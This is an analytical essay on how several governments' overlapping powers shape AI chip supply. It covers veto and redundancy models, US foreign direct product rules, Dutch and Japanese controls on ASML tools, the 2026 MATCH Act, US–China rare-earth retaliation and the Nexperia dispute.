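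Fewer applications succeed when every authority must approve them. If three authorities each independently approve 80% of applications, about 51% pass all three. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), Heimann extended Landau's theory to cover two kinds of error: acting when one shouldn't and failing to act when one should. Adding vetoes reduces the first and increases the second.

The next table shows both errors. Each authority refuses half of the unlawful applications it receives and approves 80% of the lawful ones. The results depend on whether an applicant needs every authority's approval or only one.

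| Authorities | All must approve: unlawful stopped | All must approve: lawful passed | One approval is enough: unlawful stopped | One approval is enough: lawful passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 25% | 96% |
| 3 | 88% | 51% | 13% | 99% |

So the same three officials can form a strict system or a very lax one. If a chip buyer refused in one country can get the same chips from another, the right-hand columns are the better guide. It is a mistake to count regulators without first checking whether buyers can do this.

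All of these figures assume that regulators are independent, which they rarely are. A Boeing 747 has four engines and can fly relatively safely on one, but in 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four near Jakarta because it flew through a single cloud of volcanic ash. A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, states the general rule that no amount of redundancy can reduce the chance of failure below the chance of an event that disables every part at once.

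For inspectors, that common cause could be shared data. Suppose both work from the same customs records, and 30% of violations never appear there. Each inspector still catches half of all violations, which means about 71% of the visible ones. Together they now catch 64% instead of 75%, and even a hundred inspectors using the same records could not catch more than 70%. But if one inspector checks shipping, the other checks data centres, and each catches a different half of the violations, together they catch everything.

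Shared political leadership has a similar effect. A president who wants a sale to go ahead can pressure both the licensing office and the customs service, so that both checks fail together. But shared leadership can also reduce the number of applications blocked. If three authorities all follow one leader who approves 80% of applications, 80% pass, compared with about 51% if each authority independently approved 80%. Independence makes regulators better at catching violations but also more likely to block lawful trade.

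### What the company does

Besides applying for permission and paying, the company in practice responds to what each authority offers or threatens. In *Common Agency* (1986), Bernheim and Whinston studied several parties, called principals, who separately try to influence one agent by offering payments that depend on the results. The principals get the agent's action at the lowest total cost to themselves, but it is usually not the action they would have chosen together. They do choose efficiently if cooperation would have let them get the ideal action at its ideal cost, for instance when they can all see exactly what the agent does.

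An example with invented numbers shows why the form of the influence matters. A company would earn 2 from a chip sale. Government A would pay up to 6 to prevent the sale, and government B would pay up to 9 to make it happen. If A offers 6, B needs to offer only 4, because the company also earns 2 from the sale itself. The sale goes ahead and the company ends up with 6, three times what it would have earned without the offers.

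Suppose the governments use fines instead of payments, with A threatening a fine of 6 if the company sells and B threatening 9 if it doesn't. The company does better to sell, pay A's fine and lose 4 overall. It would do even better to escape one government's reach, by leaving the market or moving the product elsewhere. Disagreement between governments therefore benefits a company when they compete with subsidies but gives it a reason to leave when they compete with penalties, and chip companies face both.

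Governments can make such threats only if they have some hold on the company. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman trace this hold to the shape of global networks, many of which have grown around a few hubs. One such hub is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send each other payment messages. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States did both with SWIFT. It obtained data on terrorist finance after 2001 and pressed for the removal of Iranian banks, which SWIFT disconnected in 2012.

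Farrell and Newman add two conditions. The state needs domestic laws and agencies that let it use the hub, and the network must be hard to leave. They expect states that suffer from this power to look for ways around the hub. The chip industry has several such hubs, so the theory fits it well in that respect. But the theory mainly explains what one state can do to others, and explains less about a hub that two governments control, such as ASML.

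### Overlap within one government and between several

Overlapping authority is normal even inside a single country. The average US law gives power to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study of how American agencies make policy together. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, prefer the term "shared regulatory space" to "redundancy", which they consider misleading because the agencies seldom do exactly the same thing. They describe four versions of this shared space.

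Two agencies may have the same function, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in antitrust. They may do similar work on different products, as when the Department of Agriculture regulates meat and poultry and the Food and Drug Administration regulates most other food. Agencies with different missions may also have to cooperate in one place, as conservation officials and border guards do on federal land near the Mexican border. Finally, a project such as a power line across federal land may need every agency involved to agree. This creates the most serious problem, since any one agency can stop the project. Chip exports can similarly need agreement from more than one country, as when Nvidia's H200 needed both American permission and Chinese acceptance.

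Legislators sometimes create overlap on purpose. It can bring in more expertise, and it makes capture harder because a lobbyist has to win over several agencies. But Freeman and Rossi think much of it is accidental. Legislatures add powers one at a time, and the result "may be something no one would vote for again". It then persists because agencies and committees defend their jurisdiction. Biber (2012), replying to their article, describes the underlying choice as whether to lump decisions together or split them among agencies, and thinks that question will never go away.

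Their answer is mostly better coordination, which a president can demand of agencies whose heads he appoints. No one has that authority over Washington, The Hague and Beijing. Raustiala and Victor addressed this kind of situation in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), which introduced the idea of a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. They studied the seeds and genes that plant breeders use. Patent rules let companies own some of this material, while a biodiversity treaty gives states sovereignty over it.

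Rules in a regime complex often contradict one another because different people negotiate them in different places. An earlier abstract of *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* locates these contradictions "at the joints between regimes". Negotiators try to avoid obvious clashes by writing broad rules that allow several readings. Officials then work out what the rules mean as they apply them, and their solutions shape the next round of negotiation. If chip regulation works the same way, the laws will reveal less about a conflict than the licences, exemptions and guidance that follow.

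### Maps of AI governance

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the regime complex for AI is strongly decentralised, with no institution at its core. They use a Council of Europe inventory that lists 154 initiatives by national authorities between 2015 and 2021 and 166 by international organisations. These totals count a set of ethical principles and a binding law equally, so they measure activity better than power. The totals also depend heavily on which inventory is used. The OECD had recorded more than 700 national policy initiatives by 2021.

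A more detailed study by Geith and colleagues (2025) coded over a hundred institutions. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, summarise its findings that the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe, and has only a weak division of labour. Guey and colleagues then coded fifteen prominent laws, declarations and organisations, adding points for emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracting points for emphasis on rights and safety. The EU AI Act scored −2, and WAICO, which China proposed in July 2025, scored +2.

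The researchers also scored how fully each institution was set up, including whether it had a budget and voting rules. The EU AI Act got five points out of five and WAICO got one. They chose the fifteen cases to represent different blocs, and they compared WAICO's founding statement with finished laws, which tend to be more specific. The result is good evidence that governments disagree about what AI institutions are for, but weaker evidence about which institutions will matter, because a body that scored only one point for its setup may never do much.

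None of the fifteen institutions issues export licences for chips, collects tariffs on them or reviews chip mergers. This is a serious gap if controlling compute is one of the more practical ways to influence AI. Trade, customs and competition officials hold much of the power over AI, mostly under laws that predate the technology, and a map of institutions that call their work AI governance leaves them out.

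### One AI authority or many?

A single international body might avoid the trouble that overlap causes. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other treaties. They mention control of large-scale computing hardware as one possible job for such a body, but don't propose a design.

Their first argument for centralisation is that separate bodies can adopt contradictory policies. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, so the ozone regime worked against climate policy until governments adopted the Kigali Amendment. A central body can also reduce duplicated effort, which helps small states and charities because, unlike powerful states,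 they can't send experts to a dozen AI forums.

The World Trade Organization shows both the power of a strong central institution and one of its risks. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with its rules. A central AI body with power over chips might likewise discourage other regimes from using chip controls they need.

Central institutions are also slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. More countries and more subjects probably explain much of the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of centralisation. A central body may also fail to adapt, and it gives lobbyists a single target. It also has to choose between breadth and depth, because strict rules may keep out the states that lead in AI, while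 rules that all of them accept may be too weak to matter.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that institutional design matters more than how centralised governance is, and that a bad central institution could be worse than fragmentation. That seems right, and the simple models help explain why. One authority would charge 50, where two would charge 66.7 between them, and it could choose a compromise between security and trade. But it would lose the second inspector, and with only one quota it would still miss at least one of two incompatible targets. The United States and China are unlikely to hand their chip controls to a common body soon, so it is more useful to ask how the existing overlap works.

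### Predictions

The theories make several predictions about AI chips that evidence could contradict.

- Where two governments can each block a sale, the stricter one determines the volume. If sales stay near the level that the more permissive government wants, the stricter one's veto is weaker than it looks.
- If two authorities want revenue from the same chips, a higher charge by one should lead the other to reduce its own. If both keep raising their charges, at least one of them probably has another aim.
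- A second regulator finds many new violations if it has its own source of information, and few if it relies on the first regulator's records or takes orders from the same politician.
- Companies that receive contradictory orders redesign products, move them or leave a market before the governments reconcile their rules.
- Where buyers can get similar chips under another jurisdiction, adding regulators does little to reduce supply unless the new ones cover that alternative.
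- The more often a government cuts others off from a hub, the more they spend on replacing it. If several years of restrictions produce no such spending, Farrell and Newman's account is missing something.

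## How can several governments control the same chip factories?

A Chinese chip factory buys machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Each of these countries' governments can stop its own companies from supplying the factory, though none can order it to close. EUV lithography machines come only from the Dutch company ASML, but a factory that can't buy an American etching machine may be able to buy a Japanese one. The United States has tried to block such alternatives by persuading its allies to adopt similar controls and by applying its own law to goods made in their countries.

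### How American law reaches a factory abroad

US export control starts with the Commerce Control List, on which BIS describes the goods, software and technology it controls. An exporter whose product matches a description may need a licence, depending on the product's destination, recipient and intended use. In October 2022 BIS added four entries for high-performance chips and related equipment and software, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a comparison of national export laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

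The Entity List names companies, people and institutions that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. A supplier may need a licence to send them items that other buyers in the same country could receive without one. The list includes Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura, and BIS added 140 companies to it in December 2024.

Both lists leave gaps, since a listed company can buy through an unlisted one, and ordinary equipment can help make advanced chips. BIS therefore also restricts exports based on how a product will be used. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence for items that will help produce advanced chips in China. BIS first defined advanced chips as processors of 16 nanometres or below, working memory of 18 nanometres or below and flash storage with at least 128 layers. It has revised the definition twice.

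The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made outside the United States, including those from factories in Taiwan and toolmakers in Japan. Such a product can fall under US control if it, or the equipment that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. TSMC uses American design software and machines, so a chip it makes in Taiwan and ships to China can need a US licence. BIS applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company, which had been one of its largest customers.

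In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to many foreign-made chipmaking machines that contain any American integrated circuit. The rule counts a circuit as American if a factory made it with American machines. CSIS concludes that this covers effectively all chips, and therefore almost any modern machine. But BIS exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which have controls of their own. For those two countries, the rule works mainly as a threat, because BIS could withdraw the exemption.

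BIS can also restrict what Americans do. Under the October 2022 rules, American companies and citizens need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if every machine involved is foreign. BIS had previously used this power against weapons of mass destruction, and justified extending it to chips by arguing that advanced chips could help to develop such weapons. In October 2023 it exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. The rule now mainly restricts American companies and Americans who work for Chinese companies.

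### One machine from Veldhoven to China

Suppose a Chinese company orders an immersion lithography machine from ASML's factory in Veldhoven. These machines print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water. They are a generation older than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which have been off limits to China since 2019 (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). China's SMIC has used DUV machines to make 7-nanometre chips, and reportedly some 5-nanometre ones, by exposing each wafer several times, but at high cost and with many defects.

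ASML first has to check the Dutch control list. The Netherlands has required export licences for the more capable immersion machines since September 2023, and a year later it took over the licensing of two older models, which the United States had previously handled. The Dutch rule covers all destinations outside the EU rather than singling out China, so officials in The Hague decide case by case which buyers are acceptable.

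ASML then has to work out whether American law covers the machine. It does if ASML ships the machine from the United States, or if controlled American parts make up more than a permitted share of its value. The 2024 version of the foreign direct product rule would also cover the machine if the Netherlands lost its exemption. Where American law applies, BIS checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List and whether it makes advanced chips.

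For now, a machine that ASML ships from Veldhoven may need only a Dutch licence. But the US government has other ways to apply pressure. ASML makes light sources for its machines in San Diego, and BIS could restrict exports of these parts without claiming authority over the finished machine. If both governments require a licence, the stricter one determines whether the machine can be exported, as the theory of multiple vetoes predicts. If only the Dutch government requires one, American officials who want to block a sale have to persuade Dutch officials to refuse the licence.

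### What the allies control under their own laws

Allied export laws developed around international agreements on weapons and dual-use goods, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members must agree unanimously on what to control. CSIS found that the allies can generally control chipmaking tools outside these agreements too, so a lack of legal power doesn't fully explain why their controls are weaker than the American ones. The allies may also lack enough enforcement staff or not want to restrict sales of these tools.

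| Government | Main legal power | What it covers in chipmaking | Power over named buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Chips, tools, parts, software and services, including many foreign-made goods | Broad: the Entity List includes Chinese chip and AI companies |
| Netherlands | Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation | Advanced tools, under a national regulation of June 2023 | None, except through sanctions |
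| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 | 23 types of chipmaking equipment, announced in 2023 | Limited to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | Mostly items on the international lists | Narrower than the US power |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | Items on the international lists, plus some controls specific to China | Narrower than the US power, but used against Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 |

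The Dutch regulation is national because the EU can't require controls on chip technology. Article 9 lets a member state control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights. If another member state also made lithography machines, it could decide differently.

The biggest difference from the US system is that the Netherlands and Japan control types of machine, while BIS can also control exports by country, company and use. For example, BIS can stop an ordinary pump from reaching a named Chinese chipmaker. Dutch officials normally have no authority over that pump unless it is on a control list or has a military use. No US ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, but China has given itself the power to apply its controls abroad.

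South Korea and Taiwan matter more for the memory and processors their factories produce than for lithography. A separate South Korean law requires companies to get approval before exporting some designated technologies, including memory-chip processes. Taiwan's government reviews Taiwanese companies' investments in China. Both governments can therefore influence where advanced factories get built and where finished goods go.

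### Foreign-owned plants inside China

Samsung and SK hynix make memory chips in China, and TSMC makes older generations of processors in Nanjing. All three long had standing permission to bring American tools into these plants without licensing each shipment. BIS announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw the two Korean companies' permissions on 31 December, and TSMC's ended on the same day. BIS was willing to license what the companies needed to keep the plants running, but not to expand or upgrade them. Around the turn of the year, it gave each company a licence for 2026 only.

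CEPA, another Washington think tank, calls the TSMC licence a concession to reality. If BIS had refused it, American toolmakers would have lost sales, and makers of goods from cars to vacuum cleaners might have run short of chips. CEPA's account explains why BIS didn't close the plants, but omits the change in bargaining power. A company that has to reapply every year finds it harder to plan several years ahead than one with an indefinite permission, and has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. BIS also learns from the applications which tools the company is using.

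These permissions also cover only American controls. If Samsung wants a listed ASML machine for its plant in Xi'an, ASML still needs a Dutch licence. South Korea's government has no formal say in either decision, although the factories belong to two of the country's most important companies.

### Repairs and the machines already in place

A lithography machine can run for decades if its owner can get spare parts, software updates and skilled repairs. Even a complete ban on new sales would therefore leave Chinese factories with a large stock of equipment. Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled in 2023 and doubled again in 2024, according to Esposito and Sergi. Some of that growth was probably stockpiling by buyers who expected tighter controls.

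ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still service machines in Chinese factories, including factories that American companies are no longer allowed to supply. This lets the factories fix faults and make small upgrades. Restricting service is one of the few ways a government can affect equipment after allowing its export. Without service, machines would gradually break down or lose precision, and Chinese engineers would have to learn to maintain them.

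If suppliers withdraw their service engineers from Chinese factories, allied governments may lose one of their better sources of information on where the machines are and what they make. The engineers are already inside the factories, while officials who want to check how a machine is used need approval from the Chinese authorities, which can take weeks.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Many members of the US Congress think BIS has been too slow to close these gaps. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* would require it to act. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026, and two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the U.S. Senate's version. The original bill would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and restricted five named Chinese chip companies, according to Tom's Hardware's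 *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Netherlands, Japan and other allies would have had 150 days to match American restrictions, according to FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the bill. After that, BIS would have had to extend US jurisdiction over their tools.

Baumgartner then offered a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for a meeting of the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April. The committee advanced the bill that day, as AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records. The revised text gives allies more time and sets out the procedure in detail:

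- Within 90 days of the law's enactment, US agencies identify "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning equipment that no country of concern makes in high volume and to a comparable standard. They also identify the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
- American diplomats start talks with allies at once, and the agencies report to Congress on the results within 120 days. The report has to assess what further incentives the allies would need.
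- By day 240, the agencies either certify that every allied supplier country has equivalent controls or name those that don't. The Commerce Secretary can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
- BIS then applies US controls to chokepoint equipment from the countries named. It can do this directly or by restricting American parts, and it can remove existing exemptions.

The controls would cover machines with any controlled American content. Licensing officials would apply a presumption of denial, refusing applications unless there was a strong reason to approve them. Repairs at the advanced factories, including remote diagnosis, software updates and training, would also need a licence. The text exempts existing plants in China that are owned and run by a company based outside China and the other countries of concern, which would leave Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC with their yearly licences.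 BIS could lift its controls on an ally that adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the bill as Congress's first major attempt to put export control into law, and predicts it would make chip controls almost impossible to change. That prediction seems too strong for the bill's April text, which would expire after five years.

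The MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until revelations about Nvidia chips smuggled to China strengthened its supporters, according to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026). On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included the act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who called this version softer than the original. Some of the April details may therefore have changed. This version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today.

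The act was not yet law on 9 December. The House and Senate had released separate versions of the defence bill and still had to settle the differences, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Just before the House text appeared, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought Congress might postpone it. He still expected enough support in Congress for some further restrictions.

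### What an ally gains and loses by joining

Supporters of the act argue that controls on individual companies can't replace countrywide ones, because a machine that enters China legally is hard to track afterwards. They also argue that American toolmakers lose orders when they obey stricter rules than their competitors, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists this disadvantage among the problems the bill addresses. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, made the security case in 2024 when she said she had to make sure "China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans".

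An example with invented numbers shows when an ally would agree. China wants 100 machines a year and buys half from country A and half from country B, though either could supply all 100. Each machine sold is worth 1 to the seller's country. Each machine China receives, from either seller, also causes a security loss to both countries, which A values at 0.8 and B, which is less worried, values at 0.3.

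| | Both sell | Only A restricts | Only B restricts | Both restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result for A | −30 | −80 | 20 | 0 |
| Result for B | 20 | 70 | −30 | 0 |

If A restricts alone, China still gets its 100 machines, and A has given up its sales for nothing. If both countries were as worried as A, they would gain from restricting together, but each would be tempted to keep selling while the other held back. An agreement that stopped either supplier from undercutting the other would then help both. In fact, B does better when both sell than when both restrict. A gains 30 when they move from both selling to both restricting, so it could still get B's agreement by paying it between 20 and 30. It could also threaten B with a penalty, which is closer to what the MATCH Act does. The April text calls for officials to assess incentives but doesn't offer any.

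Joint control depends heavily on how far the allies share Washington's fears about Chinese AI. Reiners argues that European governments don't share Washington's interest in holding it back, and that Europe even benefits when Chinese developers compete with American ones. If he is right, a common list of tools won't settle the disagreement, because the governments want different results from it.

ASML would bear much of the cost of the MATCH Act. China accounts for about a fifth of its revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Both figures roughly fit ASML's recent record quarter of €11.7 billion. The $9 billion is probably a worst case, because the April text exempts existing foreign-owned plants and ASML can't make enough EUV machines to meet demand elsewhere, although that demand doesn't directly replace lost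 DUV sales. ASML publicly opposes the act and fears knock-on effects across the chip industry (Boero, 2026, *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act*). Its German supplier Zeiss has warned of disruption to supply chains.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding Dutch export policy. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in playing up a quarrel between allies, but the Dutch news agency ANP reported the same refusal in *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers four days later, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip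 export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said there that European controls work and that nothing leaks. His claim doesn't really answer the American complaint, which is largely about sales that Dutch law allows.

Allies also have to consider how China would respond. When Beijing restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in a dispute with the United States, European companies lost supplies too. Reiners thinks China might punish the Netherlands as a warning to others if ASML stopped servicing machines in China.

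American export policy has changed often enough to make allies cautious. The Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports in May 2025 and never replaced it. In early 2026 it loosened controls on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, months before Congress took up the MATCH Act, a bill to make allies tighten their controls on chipmaking tools. An ally that gives up Chinese customers can't easily win them back if American policy changes again. The Act would partly address this risk by writing the controls into law for five years, which would make them harder for a president to drop.

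But a president might not enforce the law. ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, Sebastian Reyn, told Dutch members of parliament that it was uncertain whether the Trump administration would do so, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026). Reiners also expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly to apply the act. That could spare ASML for now, but a more hawkish successor could apply it more strictly. If the Netherlands passed matching controls to avoid American ones, Dutch law would bind ASML even while the US government was not enforcing its own act.

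## What happens when rival governments restrict each other's chip inputs?

Chinese chip factories need foreign machines and software, but foreign chip factories and toolmakers also need materials from China. The most important are rare earths, a group of 17 metals. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Manufacturers use some of these metals in strong magnets for motors and others in sputtering targets, the blocks of material from which a chip factory deposits thin films on its wafers. In 2025 the United States and China each restricted supplies the other needed, then lifted or suspended many of those restrictions in exchange for the other doing the same.

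### From the April tariffs to the autumn truce

China's 2020 export control law follows the American system closely, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. From 2023 China required licences to export gallium, germanium and several other materials, and in 2024 it banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

President Trump announced steep new tariffs on 2 April 2025. Two days later China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), which required export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement covered exports to every country, so companies that had nothing to do with the tariff dispute also had to wait for licences.

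In May the two governments agreed in Geneva to ease the tariffs and the rare-earth controls. At almost the same time, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. China thought this undermined the agreement and, according to CSIS, stopped exporting rare earths entirely. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* points out that it isn't clear whether the American trade negotiators knew about the warning. If they didn't, one part of the US government accidentally damaged an agreement that another had just made.

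The United States responded by restricting exports of chip-design software to China. The software was an obvious target because customers can't replace it quickly. BIS used "is informed" letters, which let it require particular companies to get a licence without first publishing a rule. It also used them to restrict exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics, and it suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment.

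The restriction on software lasted only a few weeks. In June the two sides agreed that China would resume licensing rare earths and the United States would withdraw its newest controls. CSIS counts permission to sell Nvidia's H20 chip in China as part of the bargain, but Chinese officials said they had not asked for it. China had meanwhile moved funding to its own design-software companies. CSIS says this effort remained urgent after the restriction ended.

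On 29 September BIS introduced the affiliates rule, which made it harder for companies on the Entity List to buy through unlisted subsidiaries. Under the rule, restrictions on a listed company also covered any business in which it owned at least 50%.

China announced its own new controls on 9 October. It added five rare earths to its list, along with processing equipment and some battery materials, and claimed authority over certain goods made abroad. The next day Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on all Chinese goods from 1 November. He and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, and both governments then suspended their autumn measures for a year.

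CSIS describes China's October controls as a response to the affiliates rule, while Just Security says they were "likely partly" a response. Just Security's account seems right, because the ten days between the two measures left very little time to write such detailed controls. China had also created the legal basis for the controls a year earlier, in Article 49 of its October 2024 export control regulations, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths*. The affiliates rule may have affected the timing of the controls more than their content.

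### Two governments, two rules about origin

China's October controls copied three American techniques, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). The first is a content rule, which covers foreign goods that contain controlled Chinese materials. The second is a version of the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with Chinese technology. The third is a 50% rule, which covers affiliates of companies on China's lists.

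The content rule in MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would have required companies inside and outside China to get Chinese approval to export dual-use goods containing even trace amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. These goods included chip and AI equipment made in other countries if it contained the relevant magnets or sputtering targets. The technology rule covered specified rare earths produced with Chinese processes, even if the ore came from elsewhere.

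China also singled out certain uses, including processors of 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, the equipment to make either, and AI research with military potential, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More*. The first American controls used similar thresholds of 16 nanometres and 128 layers. But the two systems differ in breadth. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the Chinese rules covered many commercial goods whether or not they had a security application.

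Neither government can easily establish origin by examining the product. Nothing visible on a finished chip shows whose etching machine was used to make it. A laboratory can detect dysprosium in a magnet, but would find it much harder to show which country refined it. Both rules therefore depend on companies keeping records and passing them on. According to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, China would have required foreign exporters to obtain a licence and to give each recipient outside China a compliance statement.

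Suppose a South Korean company sells an etching machine to a factory in Malaysia, and a Chinese company on the US Entity List owns half of that factory. The machine contains a circuit made with American tools and a magnet made with Chinese dysprosium. If both sets of rules were in force, the seller would have to:

- trace the circuit and the magnet back through its suppliers,
- find out who owns the factory and compare the owners with both countries' lists,
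- apply to BIS, because of the circuit and the factory's owner,
- apply to MOFCOM, because of the magnet,
- give the factory a compliance statement covering the Chinese material.

China would probably approve this sale, and the United States would probably refuse it. If the same machine went to a chip factory that supplied the American military, the United States would probably approve the sale and China would probably refuse it. The Korean company could sell freely only to customers that neither government objected to, although both governments might accept sales to most of the world.

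A company that needs licences from both governments would also have to wait for them. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of chip and information technology companies, 56% reported that US licence reviews took more than 180 days on average. The company could apply to both governments at once, but if it waited for one decision before paying for the second application, and the Chinese review took as long, it would need about a year.

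The seller might avoid one of the two licences by redesigning the machine, but it would need a magnet without Chinese rare earths or a circuit made without American tools, and both are scarce. ASML faced this problem in October 2025. Geopolitechs relays a report that the company was preparing for disruption and asking the Dutch and American governments to help it find alternatives.

The two rules have never applied at the same time. China planned to start enforcing its controls on foreign-made goods on 1 December 2025 but suspended them on 7 November. The BIS affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks.

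### How Nexperia split in two

The affiliates rule was in effect for only six weeks, but it contributed to a crisis at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. It has no role in training AI models, but it is the clearest case so far of American, Dutch and Chinese measures affecting the same chip company.

Wingtech was already on the US Entity List in June 2025, when American officials warned the Dutch government that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if its chief executive, Wingtech owner Zhang Xuezheng, stayed in the job. Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) describes the court papers that contain the warning. The affiliates rule that BIS issued in September extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia.

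The Dutch economics minister intervened the next day under the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law last invoked in 1952. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) gives a different reason from the American warning, accusing the chief executive of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity and so threatening Europe's supply of chips in an emergency. Separately, at the request of some of Nexperia's board members, an Amsterdam court suspended him and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee's management.

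The American threat probably made existing concerns about Nexperia's management more urgent. Around the time of its order, the Dutch government was trying to get the company exempted from the affiliates rule. But the court acted independently and found enough reason to doubt that the company was well run, so the concerns about its management weren't simply a pretext.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. About 70% of the company's shipments came from its packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers around the world hurried to find other supplies, as The Independent reported in *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*.

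The earlier chokepoint formula gives a rough estimate of carmakers' exposure. With 70% of shipments blocked, they would lose about 0.7 months' worth of Nexperia chips for each month the block continued after their stocks ran out, unless they found substitutes. The lost car production could be worth much more than the chips, since a carmaker can't finish a car while it lacks even a cheap part.

European governments couldn't end the shortage by themselves. China agreed to let exports resume as part of its deal with the United States. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November 2025 and called China's steps "a show of goodwill".

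Nexperia itself remained divided. Its Dutch side had stopped supplying wafers to the Chinese units, which found replacements. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang Jie, 2026) quotes the units' top executive as saying that they were mass-producing chips on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the cutoff. He was speaking at a product launch and had reason to sound confident, but the Dutch side also complains that a separate Chinese supply chain now competes with it. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers.

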